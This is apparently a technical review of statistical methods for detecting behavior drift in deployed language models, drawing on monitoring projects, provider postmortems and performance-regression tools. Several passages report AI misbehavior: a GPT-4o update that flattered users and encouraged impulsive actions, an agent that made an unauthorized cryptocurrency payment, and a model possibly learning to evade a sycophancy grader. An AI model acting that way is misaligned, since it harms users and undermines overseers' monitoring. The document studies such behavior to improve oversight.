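The published figures look much more like sampling noise than like cycles that account for a fifth of the variance. The data and code are public, so anyone could replace this arithmetic with an exact calculation that compares the variance within each set of ten responses with the variance between sets. A better test for cycles would check only a few periods chosen in advance, such as 24 hours and seven days.

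### Hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints

Most other outside records compare samples rather than analyze a long series. A well-known early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Leshin and colleagues credit it with showing that performance on specific tasks could fall substantially between updates. Chauvin and colleagues object that the versions it compared were explicitly different. It therefore showed that an update can worsen performance on some tasks, but not that a model can change while its name stays the same. Comparing only two dates also can't show whether a change was gradual or sudden.

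Continuous monitoring came later, and cost was an obstacle. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day on a set of standard benchmarks, but its author stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Logprob tracking, which needs only one token per request, made it affordable to follow many more models. Chauvin and colleagues used it to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

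They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied a lot between providers. Fireworks had nine changes on 14 endpoints, or 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints. At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users still depend on how a provider runs them.

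Nobody has confirmed any of the 37 detected changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 probably did not affect behavior. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text.

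The gpt-4o-2024-08-06 endpoint, the version that Tschisgale and Wulff tested, was one of the OpenAI endpoints with no suspected change. The monitoring ran from June to December 2025, which covered their whole experiment. An abrupt replacement of the model during those months is therefore unlikely, but the alarm rule was unsuited to detecting slower changes.

The rule compares two adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples and reports a change only if the distance between them is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The rule is this strict because the monitoring covers about 375,000 endpoint-hours, and testing every hour at the 5 percent level would have raised roughly 19,000 false alarms.

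After a step, one window eventually lies entirely before the change and the other entirely after it, so the distance between them reaches the full size of the step. The windows never span the whole of a gradual change. If the probabilities of the recorded tokens drift by a factor of 20 over 90 days, a very large change, the logprobs shift by 3.0 in total. But the two windows are only a day apart, so the drift adds at most 0.03 to the distance between them. The drift also raises the recent average that the rule uses for comparison, which makes it even harder to detect.

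Daily cycles cancel completely because both windows cover 24 hours, so each contains one busy period and one quiet period. The lack of an alarm on GPT-4o is therefore not evidence against the cycles in the physics scores.

The hourly logprobs would support better tests for slow change. An analyst could compare each day with a fixed baseline, fit a trend, or run a CUSUM, which Chauvin and colleagues mention as a possible improvement. These tests would show whether the endpoints without alarms were stable or had changed slowly.

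A series of measurements taken from outside also depends on the provider continuing to accept the same request. On September 24, 2025, single-token requests to the GPT-4.1 models stopped working through the OpenRouter gateway because OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output there. Anyone who changes a monitor's request in response has to check that the old and new measurements are comparable.

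### A change that a provider confirmed

Stability Monitor compares each new set of replies with a fixed baseline until it raises an alarm, and then starts a new baseline. In December 2025 it raised an alarm on a model served by the company Parasail. According to Leshin and colleagues, Parasail confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. This confirms that the method works outside the laboratory, though the move may not have affected refusals or other behavior that users would notice.

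In November 2025, the system monitored several providers of the open-weight model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. It raised no alarms for the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, but raised one at nearly every measurement of DeepInfra's endpoint.

DeepInfra probably did not deliberately change the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues note that providers may spread requests over different kinds of hardware and software, which makes it hard to separate a change from constant instability. If an endpoint alternated between two kinds of server, each switch could raise an alarm and reset the baseline, so the next switch would raise another, without any lasting change. A team using such an endpoint should expect the refusal rate to vary more than the binomial formula predicts, and should measure the variance over several days before setting thresholds.

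Stability Monitor also compares each provider with all the others that serve the same model, which works somewhat like a control series. If one provider diverges from the rest, the cause is probably at that provider. But the comparison would miss a change that reached all of them at once, and it isn't possible for a model that only one company serves.

### Refusals to repeat Wikipedia pages

None of these systems measures refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does, called AI Watchman. The researchers asked each model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. They fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results, and aimed to repeat the test every two weeks.

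Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1, and the Chinese model DeepSeek averaged 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese. Dai and colleagues take the difference between the two OpenAI models as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. However, 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the text as a reason, compared with 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. Without these refusals, the averages would be roughly 1.2 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 refused to repeat long texts much less often, but it's less clear that it refused sensitive topics any less.

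The changes over time are harder to interpret. The table gives every run for the two GPT models and the last two runs for DeepSeek in English. A page that belongs to several topics counts more than once, so a full run has 3,774 entries.

| Model | Run in 2025 | Entries | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | August 18 | 2,650 | 95 | 3.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | August 26 | 3,774 | 183 | 4.85% |
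| GPT-4.1 | September 1 | 3,774 | 194 | 5.14% |
| GPT-5 | August 15 | 3,774 | 29 | 0.77% |
| GPT-5 | August 29 | 2,650 | 28 | 1.06% |
| GPT-5 | September 2 | 3,774 | 44 | 1.17% |
| DeepSeek (English) | August 14 | 3,774 | 96 | 2.54% |
| DeepSeek (English) | August 29 | 1,480 | 69 | 4.66% |

Both GPT models seem to refuse more each time, but some of the runs were incomplete, which can greatly change the refusal rate. DeepSeek refused between 94 and 98 entries in each of five full runs. In its incomplete run, the rate nearly doubled, probably because the 1,480 entries happened to include most of the pages it always refuses. Fixed probes remove changes in the request mix only if every run uses all of them.

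Comparing only full runs leaves two dates for each GPT model. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the differences between those dates were significant. If every entry were an independent draw, the increase from 183 to 194 for GPT-4.1 would be 0.6 standard errors, and the increase from 29 to 44 for GPT-5 would be 1.8. The true standard errors could be smaller, because the pages are the same each time, or larger, because some pages count more than once. McNemar's test on the individual pages would determine whether the differences are significant, and the system's website publishes the necessary responses.

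A residual test is out of the question with so few runs. With three runs, the residuals from the average add up to zero, so u_1 + u_3 = −u_2. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then

r_1 = u_2(u_1 + u_3) / (u_1² + u_2² + u_3²) = −u_2² / (u_1² + u_2² + u_3²)

which can never be positive. However fast the refusal rate rose, a test for positive autocorrelation could not detect it. A year of full runs every two weeks would be much more useful. The trend test could then detect a rise of about 0.7 points in GPT-4.1's rate, if the grading stayed the same.

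The grading could easily change because it identifies refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat". Dai and colleagues compiled these phrases for each model from its first run, so if a model later began to refuse in other words, its measured refusal rate would fall. They also don't count replies that quietly shorten or replace the text, although they found such replies increasingly common in newer models.

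GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 to 60 percent between August 18 and September 1. If the topic has its full set of ten pages, that is a rise from two pages to six. Dai and colleagues suggest that the increase could reflect outside pressure over the war in Gaza. But they picked this topic out of 421 after seeing the results, and an ordinary significance test doesn't account for this selection. The August 18 run was also incomplete.

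Dai and colleagues checked the other case more carefully. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion that it had previously repeated, and GPT-4.1's refusal rate in the category rose to 30 percent. The researchers then sent GPT-4.1 four of their pages 100 times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" 100 times, but never explicitly refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular runs.

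That last result shows how unreliable a single try is for pages near the boundary. The 100 tries are also limited evidence of a change, because they all came after the apparent change and there is no similar measurement from before it. "Abortion" was newly refused in September. If its refusal probability had been 0.88 all along, a single run would find no refusal 12 percent of the time, and two runs in a row would find none about 1.4 percent of the time. A real change on that page is therefore plausible, as Dai and colleagues conclude, but they chose the page because its result had changed, so the evidence is weaker than the 1.4 percent figure suggests.

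Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs on DeepSeek and the two GPT models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Trying each page twice would double that cost and is enough to estimate the sampling noise, as an earlier section showed. Dai and colleagues estimate that repeating queries to get error bounds could easily multiply the cost by a hundred. A hundred tries per page make sense for a few pages under investigation.

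### A daily coding benchmark

MarginLab's tracker has a much longer series and an explicit significance threshold. It measures how well Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completes software tasks. In *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, qwesr123 says that Anthropic's account of quality problems in September 2025 prompted the project. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker runs 50 tasks a day from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark, using the ordinary command-line version of Claude Code, and combines the results by week and by month.

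In late January 2026, when Claude Code was running the earlier model Opus 4.5, the tracker showed a significant fall over the past month. The success rate was 54 percent over 655 runs, compared with a baseline of 58 percent. The standard error is

√(0.58 × 0.42/655) = 0.019

or 1.9 points, so the fall is about 2.1 standard errors. The table shows the smallest difference from the baseline that would be significant for different numbers of runs.

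| Runs | Period at 50 a day | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | 13.7 points |
| 350 | 1 week | 5.2 points |
| 655 | 13 days | 3.8 points |
| 1,400 | 4 weeks | 2.6 points |

The January fall was therefore only just significant, and only if the baseline is treated as exact. If the baseline came from another 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points and the fall would be only 1.5 standard errors. But the binomial formula overstates the noise if the tracker uses the same 50 tasks every day. If the true variance were a quarter of the binomial figure, as in the coding experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the fall would be about 2.9 standard errors even with an equally uncertain baseline. MarginLab could estimate the true variance by running each task twice on some days.

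The tracker also repeats its tests every morning on daily, weekly and monthly results, so one result at 2.1 standard errors is weak evidence.

Commenters raised some of these points when the tracker appeared on Hacker News. One called the daily threshold of 14 points meaningless and asked for more samples or a monthly default. Another, who co-wrote SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would lower the daily threshold to about 2 points. In another thread there, the tracker's developer agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful. The developer said running 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, which the project avoided by using a $200 monthly subscription. At API prices, the 300-task design would cost at least $3,000 a day.

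A member of the Claude Code team wrote in the January thread that the cause was a fault in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Anthropic had introduced the fault on January 26 and removed it on January 28, so the deployed system had changed even though the model had not.

The harness fault could explain the drop in the monthly average only if its effect was large. At 50 tasks a day, those three days supplied at most 150 of the 655 runs. To lower the average by 4 points, the success rate on those days would have to be about 17 points below normal, or around 41 percent. A drop that size exceeds the daily threshold, so if the fault was the main cause, the daily results should show three clearly bad days. If they instead show a slightly lower rate throughout the month, the fault was not the main cause. The two cases can't be distinguished from the timing alone or from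 a monthly average.

In early April 2026, the tracker raised no alarm while users were complaining. In a post that appears on frontpage, a commenter reported worse results from the newer Opus 4.6 and added that the tracker's status was "Nominal". Claude Code did have a fault at the time. According to InfoQ (2026), a March 26 update caused it to keep deleting the model's earlier reasoning until Anthropic fixed the problem on April 10. The fault affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, a case that Anthropic says its own tests also missed. A benchmark that works through each task without a break would probably never trigger it, however many tasks it ran.

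## What providers have reported about their own models

Outside observers can see a change without learning its cause. Providers have the deployment records, so their accounts of past problems can give the cause and the date it took effect. The accounts also describe the provider's own metrics at the time, which often showed nothing unusual.

### Three faults at once

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three separate infrastructure faults lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and September 2025. Each began as a step:

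- On August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31.
- On August 25, a misconfiguration made some servers produce tokens that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply.
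- On August 26, new code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler fault that sometimes dropped the most likely token.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On September 12, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

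The small share of affected traffic probably explains much of the delay. If misrouted requests had a refusal rate of 25 percent instead of 5 (an invented figure, since Anthropic does not say how much worse the responses to them were), misrouting 0.8 percent of traffic would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.16 points. A team sampling 500 responses a day would collect about four misrouted ones, and would need about 296,000 responses from before the change and as many from after it to detect the difference. At 16 percent of traffic, the rise would be 3.2 points, which the one-day alarm from the first section would catch about 85 percent of the time.

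Users can notice such a fault before it shows up in an average over all responses. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Bad responses therefore came in clusters, which reduces the effective sample size.

Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A team that sent the same probes to Sonnet 4 through both Anthropic and Google would have had a good control in the Google results. The team still could not have detected a 0.16-point step, but it could have shown that a larger rise in late August came from Anthropic's own servers.

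Anthropic also writes that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Despite this policy, quality can vary by accident from hour to hour, as it did when load balancing changed the share of misrouted requests.

### How several steps can look like a gradual decline

When several changes each affect part of the traffic, the model-behavior term from the first section is a weighted sum:

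m_t = w_1(t) × δ_1 + w_2(t) × δ_2 + w_3(t) × δ_3

Here w_j(t) is the share of traffic that change j affects on day t, and δ_j is how much the change raises the behavior rate in that traffic. The total can grow when a new change takes effect or when an old one spreads to more traffic, as the misrouting did on August 29.

Suppose three changes arrive on days 23, 45 and 68 of a 90-day series, and each raises the refusal rate from 5 to 10 percent in a different tenth of the traffic. The overall rate climbs from 5 to 6.5 percent in three steps of half a point. A straight line accounts for 94 percent of the variance of these steps. With 500 responses a day, the line's sum of squared residuals exceeds that of the true steps by only about twice the noise variance, which is too little to distinguish the line from the steps. With 5,000 a day, the difference is nearly 20 times the noise variance.

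Splitting the data into slices works better than collecting more of it. The first change affects a tenth of traffic. In that slice, the 22 days before and after day 23 differ by about 4.5 standard errors, even with only 50 responses a day, compared with 1.7 in the overall rate. A team that tests ten such slices needs a threshold of 2.8 after a Bonferroni correction, so it would probably still detect the change. However, the provider may be the only one who knows which slices matter, such as those based on server type.

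Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar overlap in 2026. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium, and it reversed the change on April 7. The fault that deleted earlier reasoning, described in the previous section, lasted from March 26 to April 10. From April 16 to 20, an added line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. The first two changes overlapped for about twelve days, and none was active for most of the week before April 16. The combined effect rose, fell and rose again, a pattern that a trend test can easily miss. None of the three changes affected the API, so probes sent there would not have detected them.

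Before the first change, Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, which it accepted in exchange for faster replies. The word limits passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to measure their effects, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop. The limits were live for four days, too short a time for an outside tracker running 50 tasks a day to detect a difference smaller than about 7 points.

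### Sycophancy in GPT-4o and its successors

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The behavior changed abruptly, in nearly a single step. By April 27, usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began returning to the previous version of the model the next day.

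Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live traffic) seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so no statistical test on its existing metrics could have measured the change directly. User approval was a particularly poor substitute because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the sycophancy.

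OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, all under the same model name. It did not announce this one proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. A team that took its break dates from announcements would have missed this update.

OpenAI later measured sycophancy in random samples of production responses and reported falls of 69 and 75 percent for GPT-5, but it gave no base rate or sample size. Detecting a 69 percent fall would take about 410 responses from each model if the original prevalence was 5 percent, and about 22,000 if it was 0.1 percent. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. If it used a similar grader for the production measurement, part of the fall could reflect the model learning to avoid what that grader penalizes.

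OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 3, 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model reduced undesirable responses in conversations about mental and emotional distress by 65 to 80 percent, another large change between named releases.

### A verbal habit that grew across releases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slower change. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI checked these words because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher had noticed it mentioning the creatures. The increase did not seem especially alarming, but employees and users noticed a larger one with GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

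The second investigation traced the goblin mentions to the training of a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. A reward signal used to train it gave higher scores to replies with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to replies without the personality, probably partly because later training used text that the models had written.

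Much of this growth may have come in steps, as each new model replaced the last, even though it looks gradual across releases. Use of the words also dropped abruptly in mid-March, when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4 even without that personality, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

Word counts have an advantage over most behavior rates because a program can count a word the same way every time. OpenAI published a chart of one-week averages of how often the words appeared in production. If these are rolling averages, an autocorrelation test on them would be misleading, because neighboring seven-day averages share six of their seven days. Even white noise, averaged this way, would have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 6/7, or 0.86, and a Durbin-Watson statistic of about 0.3.

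### How the problems came to light

| Change | Began | What led to its discovery | What existing metrics showed | Time until the fix began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | User reports | No clear problem | 30 days |
| Corrupted tokens | August 25, 2025 | User reports | No clear problem | 8 days |
| Compiler fault | August 26, 2025 | User reports | No clear problem | 9 days (Haiku 3.5), 17 (Opus 3) |
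| Lower reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | User reports | A small loss, which Anthropic accepted | 34 days |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | User reports | No clear problem | 15 days |
| Word limits | April 16, 2026 | A broader evaluation | No clear problem | 4 days |
| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | User feedback and internal signals | Good results | 3 days |
| Creature words | November 2025 or earlier | Complaints and staff reports | Nothing specific until staff looked | About 4 months |

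User reports probably dominate this table partly because of what companies choose to publish. If a company uses a metric to catch a fault within an hour, it can reverse the fault and has little reason to write about it. A slow change that nobody complains about would not appear either. The accounts therefore can't show how often monitoring succeeds, or how common gradual drift is compared with step changes.

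These accounts are also retrospective. The rise in complaints on August 29 is easy to explain once engineers know that load balancing changed that day, but Anthropic did not make the connection immediately. Its account and OpenAI's account of the sycophancy update give dates but no daily measurements, so outsiders can't check whether a CUSUM would have raised an alarm sooner.

### Tool misuse: cases and rates

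Most published information about misbehaving agents describes individual cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI had described 19 cases by mid-October 2026. The earliest was from January and the latest from October 6, but most were from May or June. OpenAI often discovered them months later. For example, a model made an unauthorized payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on June 26, and OpenAI found out in September.

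The cluster in May and June is weak evidence that misuse rose and then fell. The list doesn't include the total number of agent runs, so changes in that number could explain the pattern. The long delays also mean that cases from August and September may not have come to light by October. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic, which should uncover more cases even if agents behave as before.

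Anthropic's system cards also describe individual cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organization METR, includes 21 cases from recent cards: 13 for Mythos Preview, 7 for Opus 4.7 and 1 for Opus 4.6. These counts can't be used to rank the models, since a longer or more candid card would contribute more cases. Anthropic's search described earlier can be used to calculate a rate, because it covered a known total of 481 million transcripts.

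OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports misbehavior rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The company took recorded sessions of employees using coding agents and had each model generate a new final turn with simulated tools. A monitor rated misbehavior from 0 to 4. The rate at severity 3 was 0.01 percent for both models, and nothing reached severity 4. Both models continued the same sessions and were rated by the same monitor, which mostly rules out changes in the request mix or the monitor as explanations for any difference between them.

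The equal rates are still weak evidence that the models are equally safe. As calculated earlier, detecting a doubling of this rate takes about 235,000 sessions per model. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in a similar experiment, and at this rate that many sessions would contain about 12 cases.

The monitor may also miss new kinds of misbehavior. In repeated tests on 21 transcripts, it recognized 97.6 percent of known severity-3 examples. But when OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, it rated less than half of severity-3 traffic at severity 3 or higher. Human reviewers mainly look at severities 3 and 4, so a new behavior could spread for some time before it affected the published rate. OpenAI is developing further checks for unusual cases at lower severities.

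### How much production rates move

Williams and colleagues report the most detailed production measurements, from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The table shows how many replies per 100,000 a grader flagged as disallowed content in four categories.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
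| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The GPT-5.4 sample contained about 700,000 replies, so the standard error of its harassment rate is only about 3 per 100,000. The self-harm rate has a standard error of about 0.7 per 100,000, so its apparent fall from 5.0 to 3.7 could easily be chance. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its related method for forecasting such rates can't measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

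Rates also changed considerably while a single model was in use. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in weekly rates within a deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation is sampling noise, since 50,000 replies would contain only two or three self-harm cases. System-prompt updates during a deployment also contributed, so changes in the mix of requests do not explain all of the variation.

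Another comparison better isolates the effect of the request mix. The researchers used the same software to have GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own. In the most affected category of behavior, the rates on the two sets of conversations differed by a factor of about 2.5. Rare behaviors often depend on a few topics, so a refusal rate may be much steadier. The conversations also contain earlier replies from whichever model was deployed, so the factor reflects differences in those replies as well as in what users asked.

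Williams and colleagues suggest that the most recent conversations may predict a new model's rates better than a longer history. This would make sense if the mix of requests changes slowly from week to week. OpenAI lists seasons, world events and product changes among the possible causes of changes in the mix, but doesn't give figures for how much each contributes.

OpenAI could measure the persistence directly by having one frozen model reply to a sample of each week's conversations. The model's weekly rates would serve as a control for changes in the mix of requests.

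## Earlier uses of these tests on machine learning metrics

No published study appears to have applied the Ljung-Box, Breusch-Godfrey or Bai-Perron tests to a deployed language model's refusal, sycophancy or tool-misuse rate. Literature searches in late 2026 for the tests' names together with these behaviors found none. The searches could have missed studies that use other names for the tests, and companies may run them on internal dashboards without publishing the results. The nearest use is the trend test that Tschisgale and Wulff ran on GPT-4o's physics scores, which measured accuracy, not these behaviors.

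The searches did find papers that use one of the tests for another purpose or monitor a language model with other methods. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) checks residuals for autocorrelation to judge whether sensor readings invented by a language model look like real ones. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) runs a Bai-Perron procedure, among other methods, and uses a language model to explain the breaks. It compares the best break with ordinary F thresholds, which don't account for choosing the break date from the same data. When testing for one break in a stable 90-day series, this would raise a false alarm roughly a third of the time. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUMs within a single agent's run to catch a failure before the run ends.

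*The Dice Roll Method* tests for drift by comparing the first and second halves of the data for each prompt and model. One of its three tests compares average brand counts. Comparing halves is reasonable for slow drift. In the running example, the smallest straight-line rise it could detect over 90 days is about 1.15 points, compared with 1.0 for the trend test.

*RAW* (2026), which estimates how refusals affect what users do next, comes closest to a production refusal series. The overall refusal rate in its conversation logs tripled during the collection period. *RAW* recommends including calendar time in the analysis to guard against drift, although doing so changed the estimates for its largest groups by at most 0.13 percentage points. A monitoring team would mainly want to know why the rate tripled, since new models, new users and a stricter model could each cause this.

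### Residual tests with other purposes

*The Randomness Floor* used Durbin-Watson and the regression on generation order to check for artifacts in the experiment. The small upward slope described earlier adds up to 0.015 over 1,000 generations, about twice the largest gap between the three main transformer families on ordinary text (0.008). The paper recommends shuffling prompts and temperatures in future runs, which suggests that the order was not fully random. If so, the slope could partly reflect a change in the prompts, since code gave higher values than news or fiction and the regression adjusted only for temperature. A team that always sends its refusal probes in the same order could likewise mistake an effect of the prompts for drift.

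Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, asked whether agents on MoltBook, a social platform for AI agents, develop shared word meanings as people do. They measured how far each word's use shifted from week to week and calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of these shifts. The average over about 200 fast-shifting words was 0.17, not significantly different from the result with the weeks shuffled. The average was 0.31 on Reddit and 0.62 on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board, both significant.

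Lin and colleagues also ran the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, whose null hypothesis is that a series behaves like a random walk. The test rejected the null for Reddit and PTT but not for MoltBook (p = 0.33). They see this as support for the first result, but the two are hard to reconcile because a series without autocorrelation is very unlike a random walk, so the test should reject the null easily. The two tests used different series, and 44 daily values may have been too few to reject the null.

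MoltBook's record of only eight weeks also limits the autocorrelation result. When Lin and colleagues cut the PTT series to a similar length, its average autocorrelation fell from 0.62 to 0.04. Eight weekly refusal rates would be just as uninformative about autocorrelation.

In *One Step Closer to Ground Truth*, Biswas, Elahi and colleagues (2026) used the Ljung-Box test on the errors of a model that forecasts series such as electricity use, road traffic and weather. The test rejected white noise on every dataset, with p-values below 10⁻⁶. They took this as evidence that the errors were partly predictable, and trained a second model to predict them. A significant result here meant that the forecasting model had missed something learnable, not that anything had changed over time.

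Such a p-value doesn't show how much there is to learn. With about 37,000 observations, the size of the weather training set, a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.026 is enough to produce it. Forecasts made several steps ahead also have autocorrelated errors even when the model is as good as possible, because neighboring errors share some of the same unpredictable changes. The reported gains are puzzling because the final forecast subtracts only 5 percent of the predicted error. A perfect second model should therefore reduce the squared error by about 10 percent, but the paper reports nearly 90 percent for electricity use.

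### Software performance monitoring

Large software companies have much more experience with long series. They watch for performance regressions, which are changes that make a program slower or make it use more computing power.

As programmers change its code, the database company MongoDB reruns the same performance tests, the equivalent of fixed probes. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) explains that staff used to look for changes by inspecting graphs, before the company adopted an algorithm called E-divisive means. For each possible date, the algorithm calculates the energy distance, which Stability Monitor also uses, between the results before and after. It splits the series where the distance is largest, checks the split with a permutation test, and repeats the process within each part.

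In *Hunter*, Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues replaced the permutation test with a t-test because random shuffling could give different answers for the same data. The tool is now called Apache Otava, and its *Change Point Detection* lists deterministic behavior as a priority. The permutation test and the t-test both assume independent noise, so a test machine that stays slow for a week can cause a false alarm.

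*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Meta uses to monitor about 800,000 time series in production and detect increases in processor use as small as 0.005 percentage points. Its main measurement, like a behavior rate, is a share. The system regularly records which functions each server is running and uses the share of samples that contain a function to estimate how much computing time it takes.

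Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.105 percent takes about 6.4 million samples in each period, according to the two-period formula from an earlier section. One of Meta's platforms samples each of its more than half a million servers every minute, so it would collect that many in about 13 minutes, while a team with 500 responses a day would need 35 years.

**Temporary shifts.** FBDetect uses a CUSUM to find the most likely date of a sudden change, then tests that change at the 1 percent level. Many of the changes it finds are real but unimportant, because server failures, maintenance and load spikes can move a metric for seconds or hours. The table shows about how many candidates remained after each step in one month on FrontFaaS, Meta's platform for PHP code.

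| After this step | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Change-point test | 3,960,000 |
| Removing shifts that went away | 10,800 |
| Removing seasonal cycles | 8,500 |
| Removing changes below the size threshold | 5,100 |
| Merging repeats from overlapping windows | 4,600 |
| Merging related series, first pass | 1,100 |
| Removing costs that moved between functions | 650 |
| Merging related series, second pass | 210 |

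The filter for temporary shifts removes 99.7 percent of the candidates, and Meta has rebuilt it twice. The first version ran another CUSUM to look for an opposite shift, but it removed real regressions when the metric dipped briefly afterward. The second looked for a downward trend and compared the latest values with an earlier period, but it failed when that period contained a spike. The current version sorts values into 20 levels and keeps a candidate if most values after the change are at levels that were rare before. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate only if the shift is large, lasting and still present at the end.

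A team monitoring refusals should be cautious about copying this filter. The January harness fault in Claude Code and Anthropic's word limits each lasted a few days, so a filter that ignores changes that last less than a week would have discarded both. The duration of a shift also doesn't show whether the model or the request mix caused it.

FBDetect checks a time series' autocorrelations for a repeating cycle. If it finds one, it uses the STL method to split the series into a seasonal part, a smooth trend and a residual. It subtracts the seasonal part from the series, takes the difference between the medians before and after the suspected change, and divides this by the standard deviation of the residual. If the result is small, the cycle probably explains the change.

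A separate process handles gradual changes. It applies STL first, because smoothing makes a slow change easier to see but blurs a sudden one. The system then takes the higher of two early averages and the lower of two late ones, and reports a regression only if the late average exceeds the early one by a set threshold. Next it fits a straight line and, if the fit is poor, searches for a break date instead, much like the comparison of lines and breaks recommended earlier. On FrontFaaS, this process produced about 12 reports in the month, compared with about 210 for sudden changes, but the two processes filter so differently that these numbers don't show how common gradual changes are.

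**Counting false alarms.** Meta relies on its programmers to say which reports were correct. Of the month's 217 reports for FrontFaaS, they confirmed 49 as real and 21 as false, marked 123 as resolved without saying whether they were real, and did nothing about 24. Of the 70 reports they classified, 30 percent were false, but about two thirds of all reports were never classified.

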